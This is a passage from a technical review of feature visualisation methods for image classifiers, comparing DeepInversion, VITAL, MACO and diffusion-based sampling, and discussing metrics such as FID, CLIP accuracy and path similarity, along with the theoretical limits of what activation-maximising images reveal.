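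R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ̄_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − σ̄²_l‖

Here μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances that a batch of synthetic images produces in layer l, and the barred symbols are the stored values. Two more penalties discourage large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

The researchers wanted to use the images as substitute training data rather than to explain the network. In one test, they trained a new ResNet-18 entirely on synthetic images made from a ResNet-34. Both networks classified CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The new network reached 13.6 per cent accuracy with images optimised for their class alone, 30.0 per cent when the two pixel penalties were added, and 91.4 per cent when the stored statistics were added as well. The ResNet-34 scored 95.4 per cent. The statistics evidently make the images much more like real ones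 in ways that matter for training.

DeepInversion needs no photographs and no second network, because the batch normalisation statistics it uses are already stored in the network under study. However, these statistics are averages over all the training images, so they contain nothing specific to the chosen class and may lead the optimiser to add a common background texture that has little to do with the target. The method also can't be applied to networks without batch normalisation, such as ConvNeXt and standard vision transformers.

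### How VITAL builds an image

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, in *VITAL*, match the whole distribution of activations instead of its mean and variance. Their method, also called VITAL, works as follows:

1. The program chooses reference images. For a class, it takes 50 random training photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the neuron most, with no more than one from each photograph.
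2. It records the references' activations in four or five layers. For each channel, it sorts the activations of each reference from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists.
3. It passes the synthetic image, which starts as random noise, through the network and ranks the activations in each channel in the same way.
4. It compares every activation with the reference value of the same rank, then adjusts the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference. It repeats the last two steps until the image is finished.

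For example, suppose a channel has four positions. One reference image gives activations of 0, 8, 2 and 0, and another gives 4, 0, 0 and 2. Sorting each set and averaging the values at each rank gives 0, 0, 2 and 6. If the synthetic image gives 5, 1, 9 and 3, its targets, matched by rank, are 2, 0, 6 and 0, and the mean squared difference is 7. The optimiser therefore lowers all four activations, whereas ordinary feature visualisation would push them higher if this channel were the target.

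This discourages repeated patterns. If the image contains two equally strong copies of something that appears only once in the references, the loss pushes one of them down. Matching means and variances is less strict, because the values 0, 0, 2 and 6 have the same mean (2) and variance (6) as −0.45, −0.45, 4.45 and 4.45, which contain two equally strong responses.

Sorting discards position, so VITAL controls how much of a feature the image contains but not directly where it appears. This probably contributes to the difficulty the researchers report with complex spatial arrangements, such as those of ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and to the unrealistic structure they report in a Persian cat.

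For neurons inside the network, the reference images often share a background that does not contribute to the neuron's activation. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the neuron and divides its activation among the earlier features that contributed to it. In one example, the reference image for an ear neuron activated two earlier channels, one on the ears and the other on the background. Only the ears received high relevance, so the background did not appear in the visualisation.

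*VITAL* normally leaves out these scores for classes. It reports that including them for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, produced a picture of only the cap and the colour of its spore print. The usual version also showed the stem, presumably because the photographs contain stems. The paper describes this as a trade-off between making the image easier to understand and staying faithful to the network's reasoning.

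VITAL's loss contains no term for the target's activation, so when the target is a class, it affects the image only through the choice of photographs. For ResNet50, the sorted lists supply about 2.3 million reference values per class, 15 times the number of pixel values in the image.

VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. For inner neurons, VITAL takes two to three minutes per image.

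### Scores on five networks

For each method, the table gives the percentage of class images that the target network assigned to the intended class, followed by the FID (lower is better).

| Network | Standard Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21 / 422 | 29 / 361 | 100 / 36 | 100 / 59 |
| DenseNet121 | 16 / 410 | 9 / 419 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 79 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60 / 454 | 66 / 370 | – | 100 / 89 |
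| ViT-L/16 | 25 / 448 | 44 / 372 | – | 100 / 128 |
| ViT-L/32 | 17 / 332 | 25 / 281 | – | 90 / 174 |

These FID scores all use features from ResNet50, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones based on Inception. (The main paper describes its scores in the same way, but its figures for the other four networks match those the supplement gives for each network's own features.)

The researchers also tested whether CLIP could recognise the images. For each class, they averaged CLIP's representations of 80 phrases such as "a photo of a tiger", then checked which class average was closest to the image. The next table gives the percentage of correct matches. It includes Plug-In Inversion, the earlier method by Ghiasi and colleagues, which relies on augmentations.

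| Network | Standard Fourier | MACO | Plug-In Inversion | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.0 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 15.7 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 38.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The first two columns are the most useful for judging what a fixed magnitude contributes. The standard method there uses the same noise, crops and other settings as MACO and differs only in its parametrisation. The original MACO experiments lacked this control. CLIP recognised MACO's images about twice as often on every network, and MACO also had better accuracy and FID on all but DenseNet121. The fixed magnitude therefore seems to help even when the augmentations are the same. However, both methods used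 a learning rate of 1.0, which suits phases measured in radians but may be too high for free Fourier coefficients.

Plug-In Inversion, which does not use a fixed magnitude, beat MACO on four of the five networks as measured by CLIP. Its lead was large on the two transformers.

### Was MACO at a disadvantage?

MACO's scores are much lower here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where classifiers other than the target recognised 64 to 91 per cent of its images on average. Image size may explain part of the difference. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, while the VITAL comparison used 224 pixels and the same relative crop size. If an average crop is a quarter of the image's width, it is only 56 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it fourfold before passing it to the network. Crops this small encourage many tiny copies of the object, as in feature accentuation, but the test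 gives the network the whole image.

The small crops could also explain the repeated patterns that the researchers report as a common fault of MACO's images. They saw the same fault in images from the standard method, which used the same crops, so the phase constraint is probably not the main cause. ResNet50 classified one MACO image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier. Its second-ranked class was "coral reef", which would fit a picture full of small repeated parts.

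The researchers also tried images 1,024 pixels wide and found them easier to read, but ResNet50's accuracy fell from 29 to 2 per cent and CLIP's from 12.9 to 1.6 per cent. Scores for the whole image apparently do not measure how readable its parts are. Scoring crops of the size the optimiser used would be a fairer test of MACO.

### Do the scores favour methods that use real photographs?

VITAL's near-perfect accuracy on ResNet50 follows almost directly from its method. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and calculates the logits as weighted sums of these averages. If VITAL matches every activation in a channel, it also matches the channel's average, so a perfectly matched image has the same logit for every class as the reference photographs have on average. The published probabilities fit this closely. ResNet50 gave VITAL's tiger a probability of 86.1 per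 cent for "tiger" and 13.8 per cent for "tiger cat", compared with 86.3 and 13.6 per cent for photographs. The accuracy is therefore evidence that the optimiser worked, but not that the image explains the network.

FID has the same problem because it compares these channel averages, and the researchers acknowledge that it is aligned with their objective. Using five reference photographs instead of 50 improved FID from 58.8 to 40.3 but lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6 to 57.6 per cent. Averages of five photographs differ more from one another than averages of 50, so the finished images probably reproduce more of the natural variation that improves FID.

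CLIP is a more independent measure because VITAL does not match any of its activations, but it still measures only whether an image resembles its class. An unaltered photograph from the reference set would score well on all three measures without showing which of the photograph's features the network used. Therefore, when methods use different amounts of information from photographs, these scores cannot show which method explains a network better.

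One of the researchers' experiments shows how much the reference images matter. When they added 20 images from other classes to each class's reference set, the resulting pictures changed considerably. CLIP's accuracy on them fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, although ResNet50 still classified 99.9 per cent correctly.

VITAL's images contain only what the matched layers preserve of the photographs, so they are not copies, but early layers preserve a great deal. Matching only the first block of ResNet50 produced the colours and textures of the class, while matching deeper blocks added shapes and more high-frequency noise. Much of the natural appearance therefore comes from layers that process images in much the same way whatever the target. Running VITAL on a network with random weights would be informative, because if people could still recognise the classes, the photographs would be supplying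 much of the content.

For inner neurons, the researchers used a measure that does not reward realism directly. They compared each neuron's response to synthetic images with its response to the 50 photographs that activated it most. Averaged over 90 neurons, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image produced a stronger response than one of these photographs was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the standard method and 0.26 for MACO. The low scores for the standard method and MACO are surprising because both are designed to maximise activation. The mismatch between crops and whole images may again be responsible.

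### The two user studies

In the first study, 58 people completed three tasks:

- **Rating classes.** They rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched a given class name.
- **Rating inner neurons.** They rated how well an image matched the photograph crops that activated a neuron most.
- **Describing classes.** They described an image without being told the class, and a language model measured how similar their description was to the class name.

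VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favours VITAL because it makes its images from crops of this kind. The description task is more convincing because participants had nothing to compare the image with. VITAL's median similarity there was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. VITAL's class images are clearly easier to recognise than those of the other methods, though photographs would presumably be even easier.

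The second study used a multiple-choice test based on the one in the MACO paper. It had 42 participants and covered four classes and nine inner neurons in ResNet50.

| Correct answers | Standard Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 90.5% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Inner neurons | 87.3% | 88.9% | – | 95.2% |

These percentages correspond to 42 answers per method for classes and 126 for neurons, so VITAL leads MACO by three answers for classes and eight for neurons. Neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, even if we treat every answer as independent (p is about 0.24 and 0.06). Nearly everyone answered correctly with every method, so the test was probably too easy to distinguish the methods.

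Photographs give VITAL one practical advantage when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. MACO produced a single image for a channel that responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies. With VITAL, the researchers grouped similar patches of photographs that activated the channel and made a separate image for each group.

### Generators and diffusion models

Generator-based methods optimise the input to an image generator instead of the pixels, so they can reach only images that the generator can produce. Recent versions use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps.

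*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) discusses two methods that control a diffusion model through its text prompt. DiffExplainer adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, while DEXTER searches for actual words. Both are limited to what a prompt can express. For one feature of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Many internal features may have no good description in words.

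A diffusion model can also be the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) strengthens a chosen feature while such a model generates an image, then optimises that image for another 100 steps. The prior comes from the model being explained, so there is no second network's contribution to separate out.

### The closest distribution to natural images

Zhou and colleagues propose looking for a distribution of images instead of a single best one. Write p for the distribution of natural images and s(x) for the activation of the target. They want the distribution q that is closest to p among those with an average activation of at least m:

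minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where β rises with the required activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images that activate the target become more likely, but those that are rare in nature remain at a disadvantage.

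Suppose that 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 5, and 1 per cent give 10, and that the required average is 5.5. The solution has β ≈ 0.48 and changes these shares to 29, 32 and 39 per cent, with a divergence of 1.51. Keeping only the images with an activation above zero also gives an average of 5.5, but the divergence is 2.30 and 90 per cent of the remaining images have an activation of only 5. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue against selecting photographs by a threshold, because most of those selected may only just pass it. A drawback of their own solution is that 29 per cent of the images in this example do not activate the target at all.

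They also object that ordinary feature visualisation finds a single extreme image, which may be very unlike a typical one. If an image consisted of 150,528 independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the most likely image would be all zeros, but almost every random sample would be about 388 units away from it. MACO avoids the simplest form of this problem because its fixed magnitudes keep the contrast close to that of photographs, though its phases can still be extreme.

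The distribution q keeps the correlations in natural images. For example, a neuron might respond to beaks and ignore branches. If the amounts of beak and branch followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, raising the average amount of beak by one standard deviation would still raise the average amount of branch by 0.6 standard deviations. Images drawn from q therefore show the features that activate a neuron along with whatever accompanies those features in nature.

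### Tests on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw images from q using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as a stand-in for p. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, calculates the target's activation on this prediction and changes the unfinished image slightly to raise that activation. They prove that an ideal version would sample from q exactly, but that version needs a correction that nobody can calculate in practice. EnergyDPS approximates the correction and switches off the guidance once the activation is high enough, so its samples may not follow q closely.

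They tested it on 100 random features from a DINOv3 model, found with a sparse autoencoder variant. One baseline is called MACO, with a citation to Fel and colleagues. But the appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes 1,000 steps of direct pixel optimisation with simple transformations, without mentioning phase or a fixed magnitude. Unless this description is wrong, the results do not test the phase-only method, so the table below lists the baseline as pixel optimisation.

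| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimisation | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |
| EnergyDPS with a face model | 0.48 | 6.74 | not tested |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, with higher scores being better. The researchers adjusted the three main methods to reach similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for pixel optimisation and 217 for DiffExplainer.

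Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. Their individual scores average 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, slightly different from the published means. EnergyDPS has the highest average in both cases, but the two baselines swap order. The raters also disagreed about the size of its lead. One gave pixel optimisation 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57, while another gave them 2.77 and 2.90.

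The last row of the table comes from a diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces. Zhou and colleagues treat its lower scores as a sign that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But it still scored better than pixel optimisation on both measures, even though faces should be a poor guide to features such as tennis balls. The two measures evidently give higher scores to better generators, whether or not their images suit the feature.

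Images with very different content can activate a feature about equally. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to EnergyDPS that rewarded similarity to a written description of a great white shark. When they increased the weight of this objective while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18, the content of the images changed completely. They use this result to argue against adding outside objectives, but a natural-image prior is also a second term in the objective, and it too can determine which of many equally activating images appears.

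## What do these methods give up in fidelity to the network?

A visualisation can misrepresent a network in three ways. It may activate the target only weakly. It may activate the target strongly, but through intermediate activations that photographs do not cause. Or it may leave out the feature that the network uses, because the method cannot produce that feature however long it optimises. Researchers have measured the first two problems, though not for every method, and have hardly tested the third.

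### How strongly do the images activate the target?

Fixing the magnitude should lower the activation, because it leaves the optimiser fewer images to choose from. In the FlexiViT experiment by Fel and colleagues, the constraint did lower MACO's average logit, but augmentations lowered it about ten times as much. These averages are for one network and show what the optimiser reached, not the highest logit possible.

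A visualisation that activates a unit very strongly is not necessarily better, because activation far outside the normal range may reveal little about the unit's ordinary responses. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that standard visualisations usually activate units far more than photographs do.

*VITAL* reports the opposite result for inner neurons. In mean activation difference, MACO's images scored 0.97 below photographs and the standard method's scored 0.81 below, while VITAL's scored 0.16 above. This comparison was stricter because it used only the most activating photographs. The mismatch between crops and whole images may have lowered the scores of both Fourier-based methods.

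A further weakness of class logits is that raising one does not stop others from rising. ResNet50 gave MACO's tiger image a probability of 57.5 per cent for "tiger" and 16.2 per cent for "apiary", a place where people keep beehives. For photographs of tigers, the second most probable class was "tiger cat". The tiger logit alone would not have shown that the image also contained something the network associated with beehives. It would help if researchers also reported the other high logits and compared the target's activation with its activations on ordinary photographs.

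### Path similarity

Geirhos and colleagues designed a test of whether a network processes a visualisation in the same way as photographs. If a network recognises cats partly by their paws, both photographs of cats and a good visualisation of "cat" should activate the units that detect paws.

Write a_l(x) for the list of all activations that image x causes in layer l. The similarity of two images in that layer is

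s_l(x, y) = ρ(a_l(x), a_l(y))

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. The researchers average this over many pairs of images to get three numbers for each layer. S_same compares photographs of the same class, S_diff compares photographs of different classes, and S_vis compares visualisations with photographs of their own class. The normalised path similarity is then

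P_l = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

P_l is 1 when visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. If the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, for example, P_l would be 0.2.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the test to InceptionV1, using the standard method and class logits. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared them with validation photographs that the network had classified correctly. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values, so they used only a sample of the possible pairs. They estimate that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

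Path similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in colours and simple textures. But the low scores extended into layers that earlier work had described as detecting parts of objects, so the researchers conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

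The late rise is weak evidence in the visualisations' favour, because the optimiser maximises a logit and the last layers feed directly into it. The result also matters for MACO, because it comes from InceptionV1, where the standard method already produces readable images. MACO makes images readable on deeper networks, but this does not ensure that they follow a natural path.

The conclusion may still be too strong, because the test is sensitive to position. The largest layer's 802,816 values are 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, so the correlation compares activations position by position. Suppose a channel that detects beaks has four positions, and its activations are (0, 0, 5, 0) for a photograph and (5, 0, 0, 0) for a visualisation. Both images contain one equally clear beak, but their correlation is −1/3. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre, while in a visualisation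 the subject's parts can appear anywhere and are often repeated. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the low score comes from layout.

Backgrounds may also affect the similarity score, because photographs of one class often share grass, sky or water, and a visualisation that correctly left these out would score lower. In early layers, the gap between S_same and S_diff can be very small, which makes the ratio unstable. The researchers excluded a few layers where the gap was below 0.01.

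Geirhos and colleagues present the test as one that a method must pass to be trusted, though passing is not enough on its own. Photographs pass by definition, so an unaltered photograph of a cat would score about 1 as a "visualisation" of the cat logit without showing which features of the photograph the network used.

### Accentuations that score higher than photographs

*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of the test to its own method, again on InceptionV1. Hamblin and colleagues picked 50 classes at random and used every validation photograph in them that the network had classified correctly, 1,751 in total. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class with λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original photograph, set in turn to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each accentuation and the other photographs of its class.

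On average, the accentuations correlated more strongly with these photographs than the photographs did with one another. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural". High values of λ kept the early layers very close to those of photographs but gave lower scores in later layers. Moderate values did better overall, and with λ = 0 the images became more like ordinary visualisations. The choice of layer for the penalty made little difference, although the earliest and latest layers they tried did slightly worse.

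Much of this follows from starting with a photograph. If λ is high enough, the accentuation is the original photograph, so its average correlation with the rest of its class is that of a photograph. The method therefore only has to keep that correlation from falling. A photograph with an adversarial change too faint to see might also stay near the natural level in most layers.

Starting from a photograph is not enough to keep an image on the natural path, because the λ = 0 images started from the same photographs as the others and still left it. The penalty kept the other images on the path. However, the penalty directly constrains the activations of an early layer and the objective raises the correct logit at the end, so the layers in between provide the most independent evidence.

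Scoring above photographs is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that each photograph's activations in a layer are the sum of a part c, which all photographs of the class share, and a part n, which is peculiar to that photograph and unrelated to anything else. If the squared lengths of c and n are 1 and 4, two photographs have a correlation of

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20

If accentuation doubles the shared part and leaves the rest alone, the correlation with another photograph becomes

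2 / (√(4 + 4) · √(1 + 4)) ≈ 0.32

Exaggerating the shared part further would raise the correlation towards a limit of about 0.45, the same as for the average activations of many photographs. A "super-natural" score can therefore mean that the image has moved towards the average of its class. This is good evidence that the optimiser strengthened something typical of the class instead of an adversarial pattern. It does not show that the image explains the particular photograph, because the peculiar part distinguishes that photograph from the others.

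The test also leaves out the method's most useful application, diagnosing the network's errors. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated only correctly classified photographs towards their own class, while their examples of diagnosis involve a wrong class, such as the barber shop that the network took for a truck. Accentuating the barber shop towards the truck class might activate the same intermediate units as photographs of trucks, or it might raise the truck logit in some other way. One could test this by accentuating photographs towards a wrong class and comparing the results with photographs of that class.

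### Does MACO follow a natural path?

No one seems to have published a path-similarity test of MACO, although Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new visualisation method run one. Fel and colleagues cite that work among the criticisms of feature visualisation but do not report the test. *VITAL* compares MACO with several other methods but does not report it either. The accentuation test used the standard Fourier parametrisation, so it provides no evidence about MACO.

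The nearest substitute is the plausibility score, which also compares intermediate activations. MACO beat the standard method on this score. But without the typical distance between two photographs of the same class, or of different classes, we can't tell whether MACO's images come close to photographs. Fel and colleagues could calculate both distances from photographs alone.

*VITAL* offers a less favourable comparison. It used t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that similar ones lie together, to plot a ResNet50's activations just before the logits for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while images from the Fourier-based approaches, which include MACO, collapsed onto a single point away from all of them. This is not a good sign, because the standard visualisations of InceptionV1 had come closest to photographs in late layers like this one. The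 evidence is limited because distances between groups on a t-SNE map are unreliable, and the mismatch between crops and whole images applies here too.

Fixing the magnitudes guarantees very little about the path. For a single colour channel, and ignoring the borders of the image, the total squared output of a first-layer filter depends only on the magnitudes, so every MACO image produces the same total as any other image with average magnitudes. But path similarity depends on where in the layer the strong activations occur, which the phases determine, so MACO could score well or badly even in the first layer.

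### What a maximum can reveal

Even an image that follows a natural path shows the network's response at only one extreme. Geirhos and colleagues treat the target as a function f with values between 0 and 1, and assume that the visualisation has succeeded perfectly. The user therefore knows which images give the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, f_max and f_min. They ask how well the user can, in principle, predict f(x) for a new image x.

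A user who ignores the pictures and guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every function there is another with exactly the same visualisation, and on at least one of the two the user's method will do no better than the midpoint guess. This holds even if the user knows that f is a neural network, or that it is monotonic.

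The proof uses very simple functions. Imagine two units that respond to stripes whose contrast can vary from 0 to 1:

- One unit gives no response up to a contrast of 0.5, and its activation then rises steadily to 1 at full contrast.
- The other unit's activation rises steadily to 1 at a contrast of 0.5 and stays there.

For both units, a blank image is a minimum and full-contrast stripes are a maximum. At a contrast of 0.5, however, one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so the user cannot even tell whether a new image activates the unit strongly or weakly. (The second unit has many maxima, but giving the flat part a slight slope would leave only one and hardly change the example.)

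Knowing more about f helps surprisingly little. Geirhos and colleagues prove an unavoidable error of a quarter of the range if f is known to be convex, compared with half if it isn't. Among the classes they studied, only constants and straight lines in one variable allow exact prediction in every case.

These are worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether trained networks often contain such misleading pairs. The theorem is compatible with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance, because people's expectations may suit the units that training usually produces. It gives no reason to prefer photographs, since many different functions can also share the same five or ten most activating photographs.

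This limit also applies to MACO and accentuation. MACO searches for a maximum only among images with the prescribed magnitudes, so its result is not direct evidence of the response to any other images. Accentuating many photographs provides more examples, but none of them determines the response to other images.

If simple functions are easier to understand from an extreme image, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They ran the optimiser from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. For a linear function, it would not change. Units with less change in the early steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between direction change and interpretability. The relationship weakened when they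 included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity gave no significant result, so they call the evidence preliminary.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on visualisations. For other purposes, they recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

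### Features that a fixed spectrum can hide

MACO cannot produce some images, and a network may respond to what those images contain. The most obvious example is strong fine texture, which MACO can show only in small areas because its high-frequency waves are weak. Networks may well rely on such texture, as the results of Ghiasi and colleagues suggest for ResNets.

MACO's formula also fixes overall colour and contrast. Suppose a network recognised underwater scenes by a blue tint across the whole picture. MACO could make one area bluer only by making another less blue. Fog poses a similar problem because it reduces contrast nearly everywhere. A viewer would see neither the tint nor the fog, and might conclude that the network had learned to recognise fish or headlights instead.

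The constraint hides a feature because of its spectrum, whether the feature is a legitimate part of the class or a spurious cue that happens to accompany it. The handle that MACO drew for "espresso" is spurious, but its shape fits an ordinary spectrum, so the constraint did not hide it. If a scanner had left a faint regular grid on every training photograph of one class, the grid would be much harder to show because its spectrum is unusual.

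Fel and colleagues concede that informative images may have to leave the natural spectrum, and that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network effectively. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a similar conflict between revealing spurious features and staying close to the original photograph. Its penalty is especially strong for faint, fine patterns, so accentuations may also understate a network's use of texture.

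Later work does not always repeat the warning. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) justifies its use of MACO by claiming that a constant magnitude keeps the image within the natural image distribution. It uses the resulting images to represent the features behind a classifier's prediction. Any feature that MACO cannot render would not appear in these images, and a reader who accepted the claim would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

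The best defence of MACO is that an incomplete image is more useful than an unreadable one for learning about a deep network. Leaving the magnitudes free lets an image contain any feature in principle, but people learn nothing from the image if they can't read it. MACO's images did help people predict a network's responses.

This justifies using MACO, but not treating its images as complete. Readers can easily miss that a feature is absent from a clear image, whereas they can see that a noisy one has failed as an explanation. An unreadable image can still be informative, because a program can measure its spectrum and the activation it produces.

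### A network that relies on a weave

A hypothetical classifier recognises linen mainly by a fine weave that repeats every four pixels, which is a wave of 56 cycles in an image 224 pixels wide. The linen logit rises by 1 for every two brightness levels (out of 255) in the strength of that wave, and by another 2 if the picture shows a hem. A typical photograph of linen has a weave 20 levels strong and a hem, so its logit is 10 + 2 = 12.

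If MACO's magnitudes are inversely proportional to frequency and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 levels, this wave has a strength of about 0.3 levels and adds about 0.2 to the logit. No choice of phases can change that, so the optimiser receives no gradient from the weave and can raise the logit only by drawing a hem. The result could be a clear picture of hems, and a viewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network recognises linen by its hems.

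Real detectors are less selective, which makes the problem milder. If the network also responded to neighbouring frequencies, MACO could line up the 81 waves closest to the weave and produce a patch about 25 pixels wide with a peak strength of about 25 levels. A visualisation of a single neuron might then show the weave clearly. A target that averages over the whole picture would gain much less from one small patch.

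Comparing activations with and without the magnitude constraint could reveal the missing feature. Without the constraint, the optimiser might raise the weave to 60 levels. The table also includes a test in which the photograph keeps its own phases but is given MACO's average magnitudes.

| Image | Strength of the weave | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of linen | 20 levels | 12 |
| The same photograph with average magnitudes | 0.3 levels | 2.2 |
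| MACO image | 0.3 levels | 2.2 |
| Image with free magnitudes | 60 levels | 32 |

The gap between 2.2 and 32 indicates that the constraint excludes something the network responds to. A network that ignored the weave but was sensitive to adversarial noise could produce the same gap, so the gap alone is not enough to identify what is excluded. However, when the photograph loses its unusual magnitudes, its logit falls from 12 to 2.2, so the network relied on them in a real image. If the network were merely sensitive to noise, the photograph's logit should change much less.

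Replacing the magnitudes also changes everything else that was unusual about the photograph's spectrum, so the experimenter should check how far the logits of other classes fall on their own photographs. If the linen logit falls much further, restoring the original magnitudes one frequency band at a time would show which frequencies were responsible. In this example, the linen logit would recover when the band around 56 cycles was restored, which would reveal that the network uses a four-pixel pattern, even without a readable synthetic image.

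Both optimisation runs need the same augmentations, and it would be sensible to repeat them without any. Enlarging each crop 1.75 times stretches the weave's period from four pixels to seven, and the detector may not respond to it at that scale. Cropping would then hide the weave even with free magnitudes, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the constraint had excluded nothing.

The only published figures close to this comparison are the average logits on FlexiViT without augmentations. They show no large gap, but an average over many classes could hide a few that depend on an excluded feature. A small gap also shows only that MACO can reach a high logit. Without augmentations, it may have done so through fine patterns unrelated to how the network recognises the class in photographs. The test on photographs is therefore more informative, and it needs no optimisation.
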